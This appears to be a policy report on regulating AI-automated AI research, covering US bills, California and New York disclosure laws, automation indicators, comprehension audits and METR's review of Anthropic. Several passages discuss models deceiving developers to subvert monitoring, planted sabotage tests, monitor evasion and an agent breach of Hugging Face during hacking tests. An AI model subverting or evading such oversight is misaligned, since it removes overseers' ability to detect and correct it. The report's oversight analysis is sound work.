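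A better bill would regulate the use of AI in building successors and combine these tests. A measured jump in the rate of progress could bring a stricter approval rule into force. Whoever approved a large training run would then have to show an auditor that people at the company understood the safety-critical changes without relying on AI to explain them, a standard that Clymer and colleagues proposed in 2025. Judging whether someone understands a training run would be hard and sometimes subjective, but this requirement would distinguish GPT-5.3-Codex from the imagined later model, which requiring only a signature doesn't do.

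### Constitutional and administrative limits

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) examines how American courts might treat such laws. Scher works at MIRI, which Khanna consulted, and both authors favour restricting dangerous AI. They compare two policies that lawmakers could easily confuse.

Approval regulation requires a developer to show that a product is safe before building or selling it. Aircraft makers need one approval for a design and another to manufacture it, and nuclear operators need a permit to build a reactor and a licence to run it. For AI, the government could require approval to train a model, publish its weights or offer it to customers. Research classification restricts the spread of knowledge. Under the Atomic Energy Act, the US government keeps certain nuclear research secret, and a similar law could stop scientists from publishing a more efficient way to train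 AI.

The difference matters because the First Amendment protects speech, and Mark and Scher expect that protection to cover the algorithms behind a model but not its weights. Their main precedent is a 1990s case about Daniel Bernstein, who needed a government licence to share an encryption program. A district court treated software as a topic of speech. Mark and Scher read the appeal decision as not extending protection to object code, the form of a program that instructs a machine rather than a person. The case is not binding, and the Supreme Court never settled the question.

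Classifying AI research would be a prior restraint, which means the government blocks speech in advance instead of punishing it afterwards. Courts presume that a classic prior restraint is unconstitutional unless the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat to public safety. A long-term warning about self-improving AI would have trouble meeting that test. Licensing is legally safer. Mark and Scher think a court would probably uphold a licensing system with adequate procedures, even if it decided that training or releasing a model was a form of speech.

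As described so far, both bills mostly regulate building and using AI, which puts them on the legally stronger side of this distinction. But a researcher could still publish a technique that makes self-improvement easier, and a developer abroad could use it. Stopping that would require classifying the research, which would be much more likely to lose in court.

Administrative law is a further obstacle. Under the major questions doctrine, an agency needs clear authority from Congress to make decisions of great economic or political importance, so no agency could safely build a licensing system out of existing law. Even with new authority, an agency would normally have to publish each proposed rule, invite comments and respond to them, which often takes a year or more. Mark and Scher think the largest obstacle to approval regulation is that this process is so much slower than AI development.

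Both bills keep restrictions in place while officials write the rules. Developers would therefore have a strong reason to want the rules finished, whereas companies usually benefit when a regulator is slow. The president would also have considerable influence, because the president would appoint the secretary who runs the Sanders and Casar department. A president who disliked the pause could hurry through weak rules to end it. Another could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, so that the department was not "fully staffed".

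Criminal penalties add a problem that licensing alone would not, because courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids. The Sanders and Casar bill doesn't define recursive self-improvement, and whether a model "greatly" accelerates research is a matter of degree. An engineer facing 20 years in prison would have a good argument that the law gave no fair warning.

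### Objections and replies

President Trump objects that restrictions would help China. At the United Nations in September, he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. He also thinks that companies will police one another because an accident could destroy them, and he has signed a voluntary accord with their chief executives. House Speaker Mike Johnson also fears losing to China. According to Common Dreams, he said that Congress is "less qualified" than the people building the technology and that any guardrails should be voluntary.

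Casar compares the competition with China to a race towards a cliff, which nobody wins by arriving first. In MeriTalk's *Rep. Casar*, he also argues that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so an American pause would slow them down too. That is plausible, but Chinese developers could still use the pause to catch up and then continue on their own. The bill therefore depends heavily on the treaty that Casar wants to negotiate at the same time. Khanna thinks China would agree because its leaders also fear losing control of AI. Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in September to begin a dialogue on AI risks, but that is a much smaller commitment than allowing inspectors into laboratories.

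Supporters have the better argument on self-policing. A company may lose everything in an accident, but it doesn't bear everyone else's losses, so it will accept more risk than the public would. Casar says that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on a company's tolerance for risk. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer who support the bill. Johnson's point about expertise is a partly valid objection to Congress writing technical definitions into law, but both bills would leave most technical decisions to a specialised agency.

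Ball raised a more careful objection in early 2026, before either bill existed. Ball agreed that automated AI research matters a great deal, but doubted that officials could design good standards for it and thought that trying would probably make safety practices worse. More capable AI would also change which standards were possible and desirable. Ball therefore preferred to leave the details to developers for now and have private auditors check whether they kept their promises, much as accountants check a company's finances under public oversight.

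The events of July weakened Ball's case for trusting developers with the details, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic knew that its test environments were open. The Sanders and Casar bill supports the other half of his argument, because its definition of a precursor is the kind of mistake he predicted. Ball and Khanna both favor auditors, but they disagree about whether the auditors should work for a public agency and whether anything should be illegal in the meantime. Casar doesn't want to rely on auditors paid by the companies and wants a federal agency like the one for nuclear weapons.

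### Prospects in the new Congress

Both versions of the Sanders and Casar bill were still in committee when Democrats won the midterms, and like the AI Kill Switch Act, they will lapse in January unless Congress passes them first. Casar has since suggested a "skinny bill" that would restrict only recursive self-improvement, until people have better control of it. He hopes for Republican votes, but when an interviewer asked how the ban would work, he referred to the larger bill. The skinny bill would need a better definition of what it restricts, because it would contain little else.

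In September, Casar cited a poll by the progressive think tank Data for Progress in which about 70% of Americans backed an immediate ban on superintelligence, according to WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026). The poll asked about superintelligence, so it doesn't show that voters would also give up today's AI research tools. The Alliance for Secure AI, which advocates AI safety, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

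Trump's veto is the largest obstacle, and AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) suggests that the bills would be hard to pass even with Democrats in charge. Overriding a veto requires two-thirds of each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. Even if every Democrat agreed, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. They would need only about four Republican senators to get past a filibuster, the Senate's usual way of blocking a bill.

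It is also unclear which committee would be in charge. The House sent the Sanders and Casar bill to its oversight committee and the AI Kill Switch Act to Homeland Security. In the Senate, the ban went to the commerce committee. *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance*, from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, proposes a single temporary committee of both chambers and gives automated AI research as the reason for urgency. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become speaker, had not ruled out a select panel as of October. But Lau and colleagues report that some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee but lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who hasn't taken a position.

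A disclosure law looks more likely than a ban. Lori Trahan is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, and the new version would let states keep stricter rules. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not accepted the changes, and Trahan has published only an outline. A disclosure law could use a rougher definition of self-improvement than a criminal ban, because a company that misjudged the line would have to file a report with the government, and its engineers would not risk prison.

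## Reporting laws for AI used inside companies

California, New York and the European Union already have disclosure rules that address AI a developer uses inside the company. California's law has been in force since January 2026, New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027, and the EU has a code of practice for general-purpose AI models. But a company could comply with all three without telling anyone what share of its research AI does.

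### What the rules require

California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (SB 53) became law in 2025, exactly a year after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Most of the duties fall only on "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

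A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The framework must cover internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, either every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it gives the office in writing.

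Any frontier developer, large or not, must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them, that leads to death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true;
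- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- deception by a model to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in an evaluation designed to bring out such behaviour.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies most of this. The final text, in the New York State Assembly's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same thresholds and four kinds of incident. But developers have only 72 hours to report an incident after they determine that it has happened or know enough to reasonably believe it has. They also need the state's agreement to change the quarterly schedule.

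DIGIT, a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, will run the system. According to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, the registration portal is already open, and the attorney general announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on 17 November. Illinois has a similar law that also starts in 2027 and adds independent compliance audits, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*.

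The EU code is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points to the most relevant passage, which requires a developer's report on a model to describe how the developer has used the model and expects to use it, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. Of the three regimes, only this one directly covers AI's role in building AI.

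| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force in December 2026? | Yes | From 1 January 2027 | Yes, for developers that signed it |
| Who receives the reports? | Office of Emergency Services | DIGIT | The EU's AI Office |
| Regular report on internal use | Summary of risk assessments, normally quarterly | Summary of risk assessments, normally quarterly | Description of use in each model's report |
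| Deadline for incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| What the public sees | Framework, reports on released models, yearly anonymised incident data from 2027 | Framework, reports on released models, yearly anonymised incident data from 2028 | Summaries, where needed to assess or reduce systemic risk |
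| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

The American fines are small. California's maximum is $1 million, which even the smallest company the state counts as large earns in less than a day. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, amendments to the bill, SB 53, cut the maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential. The penalty clause also covers only large developers, so a smaller frontier developer must report incidents but faces no fine under SB 53 if it doesn't.

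The strongest part of both state laws may be that a large developer can be fined for breaking its own framework. If the framework says that an expert checks every change to the company's training code, skipping the check would be a violation. The weakness is that the company writes the framework, so it has a reason to promise as little as possible. It can also change the framework, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

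### Why the rules reveal little about automated research

The state laws require developers to report on catastrophic risk but let them decide what an assessment of that risk should cover. If a company concluded that the risk had not changed, its quarterly summaries could omit a rise in AI's share of its research from 1% to 26%. The summaries are also exempt from both states' public records laws.

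Both states require the public reports only for deployed models, and define deployment as making a model available to a third party. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish one for a model that only designs its successors. The EU code has a similar gap, because a developer must report when it places a model on the market, which could be long after its staff started using it. Journals' rules on disclosing AI use don't help much either, because companies leave much of this research unpublished.

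The definition of an incident is also narrow. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July injured nobody, and nothing public suggests damage near $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. OpenAI was testing hacking, not deception, so the exception for evaluations might not have protected it. But California would have had to show that the agents deceived OpenAI in order to subvert its controls, and that this materially increased catastrophic risk. If both were true and the reporting period began on 20 July, the deadline would have been 4 August in California and under H.R. 9917, and 23 July in New York. OpenAI's warnings in May would probably not have counted.

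Employee reports could fill some of the gap. California's SB 53 protects employees who report a substantial danger to the public, but only if their job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel with monthly updates. Other employees, such as an engineer who notices that nobody reads the agents' code any more, have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

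New York could improve its reports without a new law. According to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), DIGIT may issue regulations that add reporting or publication requirements, so DIGIT could try to require figures on research automation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power.

### Fourteen indicators of automation

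*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 indicators that such a rule could draw on. They are meant to measure the extent of automation, the pace of progress and the "oversight gap", which is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets.

| Indicator | What it could reveal | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on tests of AI research skills | Early warning that AI could do the work | Real research is messier, and test answers can leak into training data |
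| AI alone compared with people and mixed teams | Whether people still improve the result | The answer depends on the tasks and the people's skill |
| Planted sabotage attempts | How often oversight catches an AI told to cheat | An AI that cheats unprompted may act differently |
| Tests for misaligned behaviour | How much watching a model needs | A model may recognise the test and behave better |
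| Computing needed to reach a fixed score | How fast AI is becoming more efficient | The figure doesn't separate AI's help from better data or larger training runs |
| Staff estimates of their own speed-up | Which tasks and teams gain most | People misjudge their gains and stop counting tasks they have handed over |
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | Whether AI shapes choices such as starting a large training run | Staff may play down AI's role |
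| How researchers spend their time | A shift from doing research to checking AI's work | An hour of review may be careful or inattentive |
| Defects found in AI's work | How many errors get past review | A company that looks less finds less |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Whether the need for oversight is growing | Poor monitoring produces a low count |
| Number of researchers and spread of their performance | Whether fewer people are doing the work | Hiring also follows funding, and may rise until automation is complete |
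| Division of computing power | Growth in the work of internal AI agents | More efficient models need less computing for the same work |
| Computing's share of research spending | A shift from staff to machines | Chip prices and larger training runs also change it |
| List of what AI may do without approval | How much authority people have delegated | Practice may differ from the list, and approval may be a formality |

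Computing's share of a developer's spending can rise without any automation. If a developer spends $6 billion on computing for research and $4 billion on everything else, computing makes up 60% of its spending. If the price of computing then rises by half, the computing for the same research costs $9 billion and the share rises to 69%.

Counts of subversion have a worse problem, because they reward companies for not looking. A developer that installs better monitors will find more sabotage and appear more dangerous than a careless rival. The planted attempts can partly correct for this. Ten real detections suggest about twenty real attempts if the monitors catch half of the planted ones, but about a hundred if they catch one in ten. This assumes that real sabotage is as easy to spot as the planted kind, which is doubtful, but the number of detections and the catch rate are much more informative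 together than either is alone.

Most of the indicators also measure automation that has already happened. If AI did nearly all of the research but people still chose its direction, that one human task might keep progress slow. Automating it could then speed up research dramatically while hardly changing the indicators, so a government that waited for a large jump in them might wait too long.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues recognise that the companies, which would collect most of the data themselves, might understate automation to avoid government intervention. They suggest that outside organisations run the surveys or check the results. They recommend that governments start with confidential reports on AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the allocation of computing power, and the share of spending that goes to computing.

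### What a report on internal use could contain

Charnock and colleagues would have reporting laws cover any model that a developer uses for "privileged tasks", such as AI research, generating training data, evaluating models or maintaining core infrastructure, even if customers can also use the model. This is sensible, because otherwise a developer could avoid reporting on its main research model by also selling access to it.

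The proposed questions fall into four groups, beginning with **capabilities**. Developers would explain how an internal model is related to their public ones, which helps outsiders infer what safety training it has had. They would report its scores on a few tests of research and coding, although the best models may soon score too high for these tests to distinguish them. They would also report what share of their internal AI use goes to internal models, and describe where those models are much more capable than the public ones. These descriptions would be very useful to a government preparing for new cyberattacks, but a company could just write "moderately stronger" unless the rule required examples.

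**Usage** covers the tasks the models do, how long they typically work without human direction, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. The typical duration can miss a few agents that run for days. The share of reviewed changes is probably the best single figure in either paper, since a flaw in the training pipeline can pass into the next model. But a developer could easily inflate it by combining a hundred changes into one and having an expert approve it after a quick look, so the report would have to define a change and describe the review.

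To report on **safety measures**, developers would list their safeguards, explain how they had tried to defeat them, and give scores on tests for misaligned behaviour and for how well a monitor can follow a model's reasoning. A long list of safeguards may look impressive even if none works well, and a company could choose stress tests that it expects to pass. Too much detail could also help hostile users, or a misaligned model, learn how to avoid the monitors.

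The last group, **governance**, covers forbidden uses, rules and reporting channels for staff, how often the company revises its practices, who has access to the models, and which behaviours the company watches for and how it plans to respond. Asking about planned responses could have exposed OpenAI's problem in June, when its staff had an alert but no rule for when to stop. Written rules can still differ from practice. Companies may also avoid investigating themselves if they have to publish what they find, or use a rival's weaker rules to excuse their own.

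As a first step, Charnock and colleagues would have developers report only on monitored behaviours and responses, differences from public models, safeguards, and expert review of the training pipeline. Developers would report after any significant change in how they use the models, and at least every 90 days. A quarter with few changes would need only a short update.

They think developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because published frameworks create a written record that others can check later. That seems optimistic. The fines are small, and because the detailed reports would be confidential, very few people could compare the record with what the company does.

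### A developer whose AI leads 26% of its research

A hypothetical developer has the same figures as Anthropic, with AI leading 26% of its research in August, up from 1% in March. It earns more than $500 million a year, operates in California and New York, and has signed the EU code. It hasn't had a reportable incident.

- **California:** It publishes a framework with a section on internal use, and sends a quarterly summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk. It has no duty to include the 26% figure or the rise since March.
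- **New York:** From January, it sends much the same summary to DIGIT. It also registers, and if it is privately held it has to name everyone who owns at least 5% of the company. The state would therefore know more about its shareholders than about its research agents.
- **EU:** When it releases its next model, its report has to describe how it uses the model in AI development. "Our staff use the model for coding and experiments" might be enough, since the code doesn't demand a percentage.

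Even if the developer disclosed the 26% figure, it would need explaining. Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, point out that a person who supervises and approves work that AI "leads" may not understand it.

A fuller report would break the figure down. Suppose the developer completed 10,000 research tasks in the quarter, and AI led 2,600 of them. Of those, 400 changed the training pipeline, and experts reviewed 300 of the 400. The company could truthfully announce that unreviewed AI-led changes to the training pipeline made up only 1% of its research tasks, even though a quarter of the AI-led changes that matter most had received no expert review. The report should give both figures, along with the same numbers for the previous quarter.

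A report should also state how long agents worked without direction and whether they could start training runs without approval. It should compare the real sabotage attempts that monitors found with the share of planted attempts they caught. Because an expert can review a change without understanding it, a good report would also include some evidence that people still understand what the AI produced.

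### Testing whether people understand the work

Comprehension audits are meant to supply that evidence. Under the proposal by Bodkin and colleagues, independent auditors with long-term access to a developer pick a piece of research, such as a completed experiment or a change to the training method. They study its code, results and decision records. Then, at short notice, they call the people responsible to a meeting that resembles a thesis defence and lasts perhaps 90 minutes.

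The staff have to explain what they built, why they designed it that way, how it can fail and what the results mean. They can use AI tools to find and display their work, but not to produce answers. No one needs to know everything, as long as someone can explain each important part. The staff need to understand the design, the code and the research process thoroughly, and know the findings well. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because nobody in the industry fully can.

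The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass with a deadline for improvement, or a failure. After a failure, the developer may not release anything that depends on the work, even for internal use, until its staff have shown that they understand it. After repeated failures, the responsible unit's authority to release anything would be suspended, and it would have to withdraw affected releases. Staff can appeal to a review board. The company may not punish individuals for a poor result, because people who fear for their jobs will rehearse answers and hide what they don't know.

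A few audits can detect widespread ignorance. If a fraction *f* of a company's projects would fail, the chance that *n* randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. With a failure rate of 25%, 17 audits a quarter have a 99% chance of finding a failure, but with a rate of 5%, the company would need 90 audits for the same chance. Even if all 17 audits passed, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 16%, so auditors would also have to look for warning signs, such as very little human activity in the records of a large project.

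Nobody has yet tried these audits at a frontier developer, so there is no direct evidence that they work. There is better evidence that they are needed. Bodkin and colleagues cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin in which AI assistance impaired developers' understanding of an unfamiliar programming library. They also quote OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore".

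Their own study looked at open-source AI projects from 224 organisations on GitHub, a site where developers share code. They compared the first quarter of 2024, before AI agents were common, with the three quarters ending in June 2026. The typical regular contributor submitted 183% more code at the end than at the start. Human comments per line of code fell to 36% of the 2024 level for changes with traces of AI use and to 46% for changes without them.

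These figures suggest that reviewers' attention has not kept up with the amount of code. If people wrote the same number of comments on 2.83 times as much code, comments per line would fall to about 35% of the earlier rate, close to what the study found. This doesn't prove that reviewers understand less, because some AI-written code may need fewer comments, and other AI tools may catch errors people used to point out.

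The results were more mixed for the share of changes that received any human review. This share stayed at about 80% for changes without detected AI use. It was typically 8 percentage points lower for changes with detected AI use, but the gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor. Review was much rarer for accounts that submit very large volumes of code, where the share fell from about 50% to below 30%, or to about 40% among projects that were active throughout. These accounts are the closest match to automated research, but there were only 42 of them, and the researchers classified them by volume rather than by proven AI use. Open-source projects also differ from a company's private research in many ways.

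Still, comprehension audits measure something that none of the 14 indicators measures directly. They would also be hard to pass just by adding signatures, although staff could cram if they guessed which project would be audited next. A pilot without penalties would be a cheap way to find out whether different auditors give the same grades, and no release should depend on an audit until that is known.

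### Federal reporting proposals

The proposed Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would collect information about automation itself, including measurements of work that no person has reviewed. This information is much more relevant to the real concern than a summary of catastrophic risk. However, participation would be voluntary, and a developer that leaves most of its agents' work unreviewed has a reason to stay out, so the reports might make the industry look more careful than it is. A voluntary scheme could still be useful for a year or two while developers and officials agree on what counts as a review, as long as Congress then made it compulsory.

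Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act (H.R. 9477) would set a seven-day deadline for reporting incidents, between California's 15 days and New York's 72 hours. Both states can let companies follow a federal reporting rule instead of the state's own if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal deadline would be strict enough for California, but New York would have good grounds to reject it, so companies there might still have to file within 72 hours. Incident reports also can't track automation that is going smoothly, since a developer could automate all of its research and never file one if nothing went wrong.

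The draft Great American AI Act would pre-empt, or override, state laws on model development. The most obvious candidates are SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since both regulate the companies that train frontier models. SB 53 already provides that it doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it.

With a single national standard, developers would prepare one report instead of several, and officials could compare companies more easily. But the state summaries are the only regular reports on internal use that American law requires. If Congress ended these reports without a federal replacement, the government would know less about automated research than it does now. It would be better to end the state duties only when an equivalent federal duty takes effect. Congress could also set a minimum standard and let states go further, as Lieu proposes.

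### Trade secrets, security and the race

Companies have good reasons to keep some of this information private. Charnock and colleagues note that details of computing use could reveal a new training run long before release, and that descriptions of safeguards could help attackers. Disclosing a large shift of computing towards internal research could also push rivals to make the same shift. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence in METR's November assessment of the company's progress, saying it could help other developers speed up.

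The trade-secret argument is much weaker for general figures, because some companies already publish them. Anthropic has released the share of work that Claude leads, and Bodkin and colleagues report that OpenAI has published figures on agents' success rates and how often people intervene. A company that uses such numbers to advertise its progress can hardly claim that a legal duty to publish them would seriously harm it. A duty would also require companies to publish the numbers when they are unflattering.

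Industry-wide averages, which Chan, Padarath and colleagues suggest for the more sensitive indicators, are a compromise that can hide the company that matters most, because there are so few frontier developers. If AI leads 10%, 26% and 54% of the research at three developers, the published average is 30%, and outsiders can't tell that one company is far ahead. California's yearly incident report may have a similar problem. With only a handful of incidents, the state will either make them easy to identify or leave out most of the interesting details.

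It makes sense for reporting laws to divide information by how much harm its release could do. The public could see the share of each company's work that is led by AI, the share of training changes that experts reviewed, the number of incidents, and a general description of what agents may do without approval. Regulators could receive the exact division of computing power, the weaknesses of particular safeguards, and the results of individual audits. Some of this could become public later, once it would no longer help a competitor.

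Confidential reports are only useful if the officials who receive them can understand and share them. California sends its reports to an office that works mostly on wildfires and earthquakes. New York is setting up a research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in funding, to evaluate advanced AI and help DIGIT review companies' frameworks. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, suggests that New York use an existing platform for financial regulators to share reports securely with other states.

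## Company thresholds, outside evaluators and voluntary delays

California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so the effect of these laws depends largely on what developers promise to do as AI takes over their research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each set thresholds for this automation, which are levels of capability or speed at which the company must take further precautions. On 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold. Five days earlier, the evaluators at METR had estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before.

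### What the thresholds measure

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a threshold based on the pace of progress. Redwood Research describes the threshold as a doubling of that pace, which Anthropic calls "dramatic acceleration". The threshold applies whether Anthropic observes such a speed-up or only expects one.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (in its April 2025 version) and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (in its September 2025 version) each have two levels:

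| | What has to happen | What the company must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI progress runs at twice the earlier rate, or the company expects it to | Add safeguards and justify the remaining risk in its risk reports |
| OpenAI, "High" | A model helps as much as giving every researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet a high standard of security |
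| OpenAI, "Critical" | A model can fully automate AI research, or a generation of improvement takes a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Tighten security and review the safety case, including for large internal uses |
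| Google DeepMind, automation | AI can do the work of any Google team that improves AI, at a similar cost | The same, with stricter security |

The same research programme could cross one company's threshold but not another's. If a generation of improvement used to take 20 weeks, it would have to take ten to reach Anthropic's threshold and four to reach OpenAI's "Critical" level. OpenAI's speed test also gives a late warning, because three months at five times the old pace would produce 15 months of progress before anyone could confirm that the speed had lasted. The test for full automation might catch the problem sooner. Google DeepMind doesn't put a number on "substantially". Its October model, Gemini 4 Argon, reached neither level, according to the model card cited by FutureSearch, a forecasting company.

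None of these thresholds measures how productive individual researchers feel. Research needs computing power as well as labour, so a company whose staff work twice as fast doesn't progress twice as fast. In a July note, METR (2026) guesses that overall progress would double once researchers were about 3.5 times as productive. Anthropic's staff had reported in March that they were about four times as productive, but the company thought the true figure was lower.

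All three companies decide for themselves whether they have reached a threshold, though internal committees and board members may have a say. The state fines may also not apply to Anthropic's threshold. According to the blogger thezvi in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for California's SB 53 alongside its scaling policy. If only the compliance framework counts under the law, breaking the scaling policy might damage only the company's reputation.

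### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had doubted Anthropic's assessments before. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the claims about automated research in the company's February risk report and found that the evidence did not adequately support the conclusion. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions. It also did not account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it.

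Anthropic's next risk report, in August, kept the risk from automated research at "low", but with noticeably less confidence. The company's best tests had saturated, meaning the models now scored too high for the tests to tell them apart, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not yet believe that AI had doubled the pace of its research.

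METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. It saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of computing use and training efficiency gains, internal surveys, and figures on how much code each team produced. It also held about 15 interviews, although Anthropic ruled out some sensitive topics and withheld a few pieces of information.

METR's headline estimate, that progress is twice as fast as it was from March 2024 to October 2025, covers only tasks with clear criteria for success. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi quotes the report's warning that the true figure could be closer to 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, progress since October 2025 was 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

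Unreleased models affected this result. Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. A few weeks earlier, the company had published an estimate of 1.7 that did not include the newest of these data. Someone who looked only at released models could reasonably have concluded that little had changed, which is a serious problem for any rule that relies on public releases to detect an acceleration.

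METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the speed-up, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), though this share is less certain than the speed-up itself. Most of AI's contribution still comes from assisting people, and METR gave little weight to informal polls in which staff reported working up to 12 times as fast. The index may also overstate the speed-up, because it covers tasks that are easy to check and progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR found no bottleneck that would stop further progress in the next 12 months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the work.

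Outsiders can't check much of this. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The agreement let Anthropic redact anything. In return, METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and whether its conclusions depended on the redacted material.

ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what drives the speed-up could give others "a roadmap". That is a good reason to keep the details from competitors but not from the government, since auditors who report to a public agency, as Khanna's bill proposes, could pass them on confidentially.

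### Observed or expected?

METR also compared Anthropic's August risk report with a private version and other internal data, and concluded that the public report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. So Anthropic's own assessment lagged behind events when it mattered, even though the company had better data than anyone else.

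Ajeya Cotra of METR read the November findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold, but it based that judgement on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

The disagreement is partly about which acceleration counts toward the threshold. If AI is responsible for 80% of a doubling, then AI alone raised the pace to about 1.8 times the old rate, just under the threshold. If all the acceleration counts, Anthropic was already at the threshold. But METR's range is 1.3 to 3, which is too wide to distinguish 1.8 from 2. Including expected acceleration in the threshold was sensible because it let the company act without resolving the disagreement. It also means that another company with the same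 data could have forecast less acceleration and said it was still below the threshold.

### The six-week delay and the 14-day wait

On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

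Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic disclosed a delay of "more than a month" to investors on 26 October, two weeks before it said that it had met the threshold. The delay therefore looks like a management decision separate from the threshold, and Anthropic could make the opposite decision next time without breaking a rule.

Tech Trenches also complains, mostly correctly, that nobody outside the company saw the original date, can see when pretraining starts, or has a say in when the safety work is good enough. Securities law is probably the best outside check on whether the delay happened, since a false statement to investors can be very expensive. It doesn't check whether Anthropic used the time well.

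How long the delay postpones dangerous capabilities depends on how much of Anthropic's progress has to wait for the next base model, what the company does with its computers in the meantime, and how close its rivals are. Anthropic is continuing smaller-scale research and can keep improving its existing models. Its rivals haven't stopped either, and the danger arrives when the first developer reaches those capabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that Anthropic loses 15% of the progress it would have made in the six weeks, or about six days' worth. If there is only an even chance that Anthropic would have been first, the expected postponement falls to about three days.

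Most of what Anthropic says the delay is for isn't measured in days. Better security could stop a thief from obtaining the new model at all, and a flaw that staff fix before pretraining can't spread to later models. The delay may also influence lawmakers or competitors by example. But it probably does little to slow AI down, because it postpones only one training run at one company.

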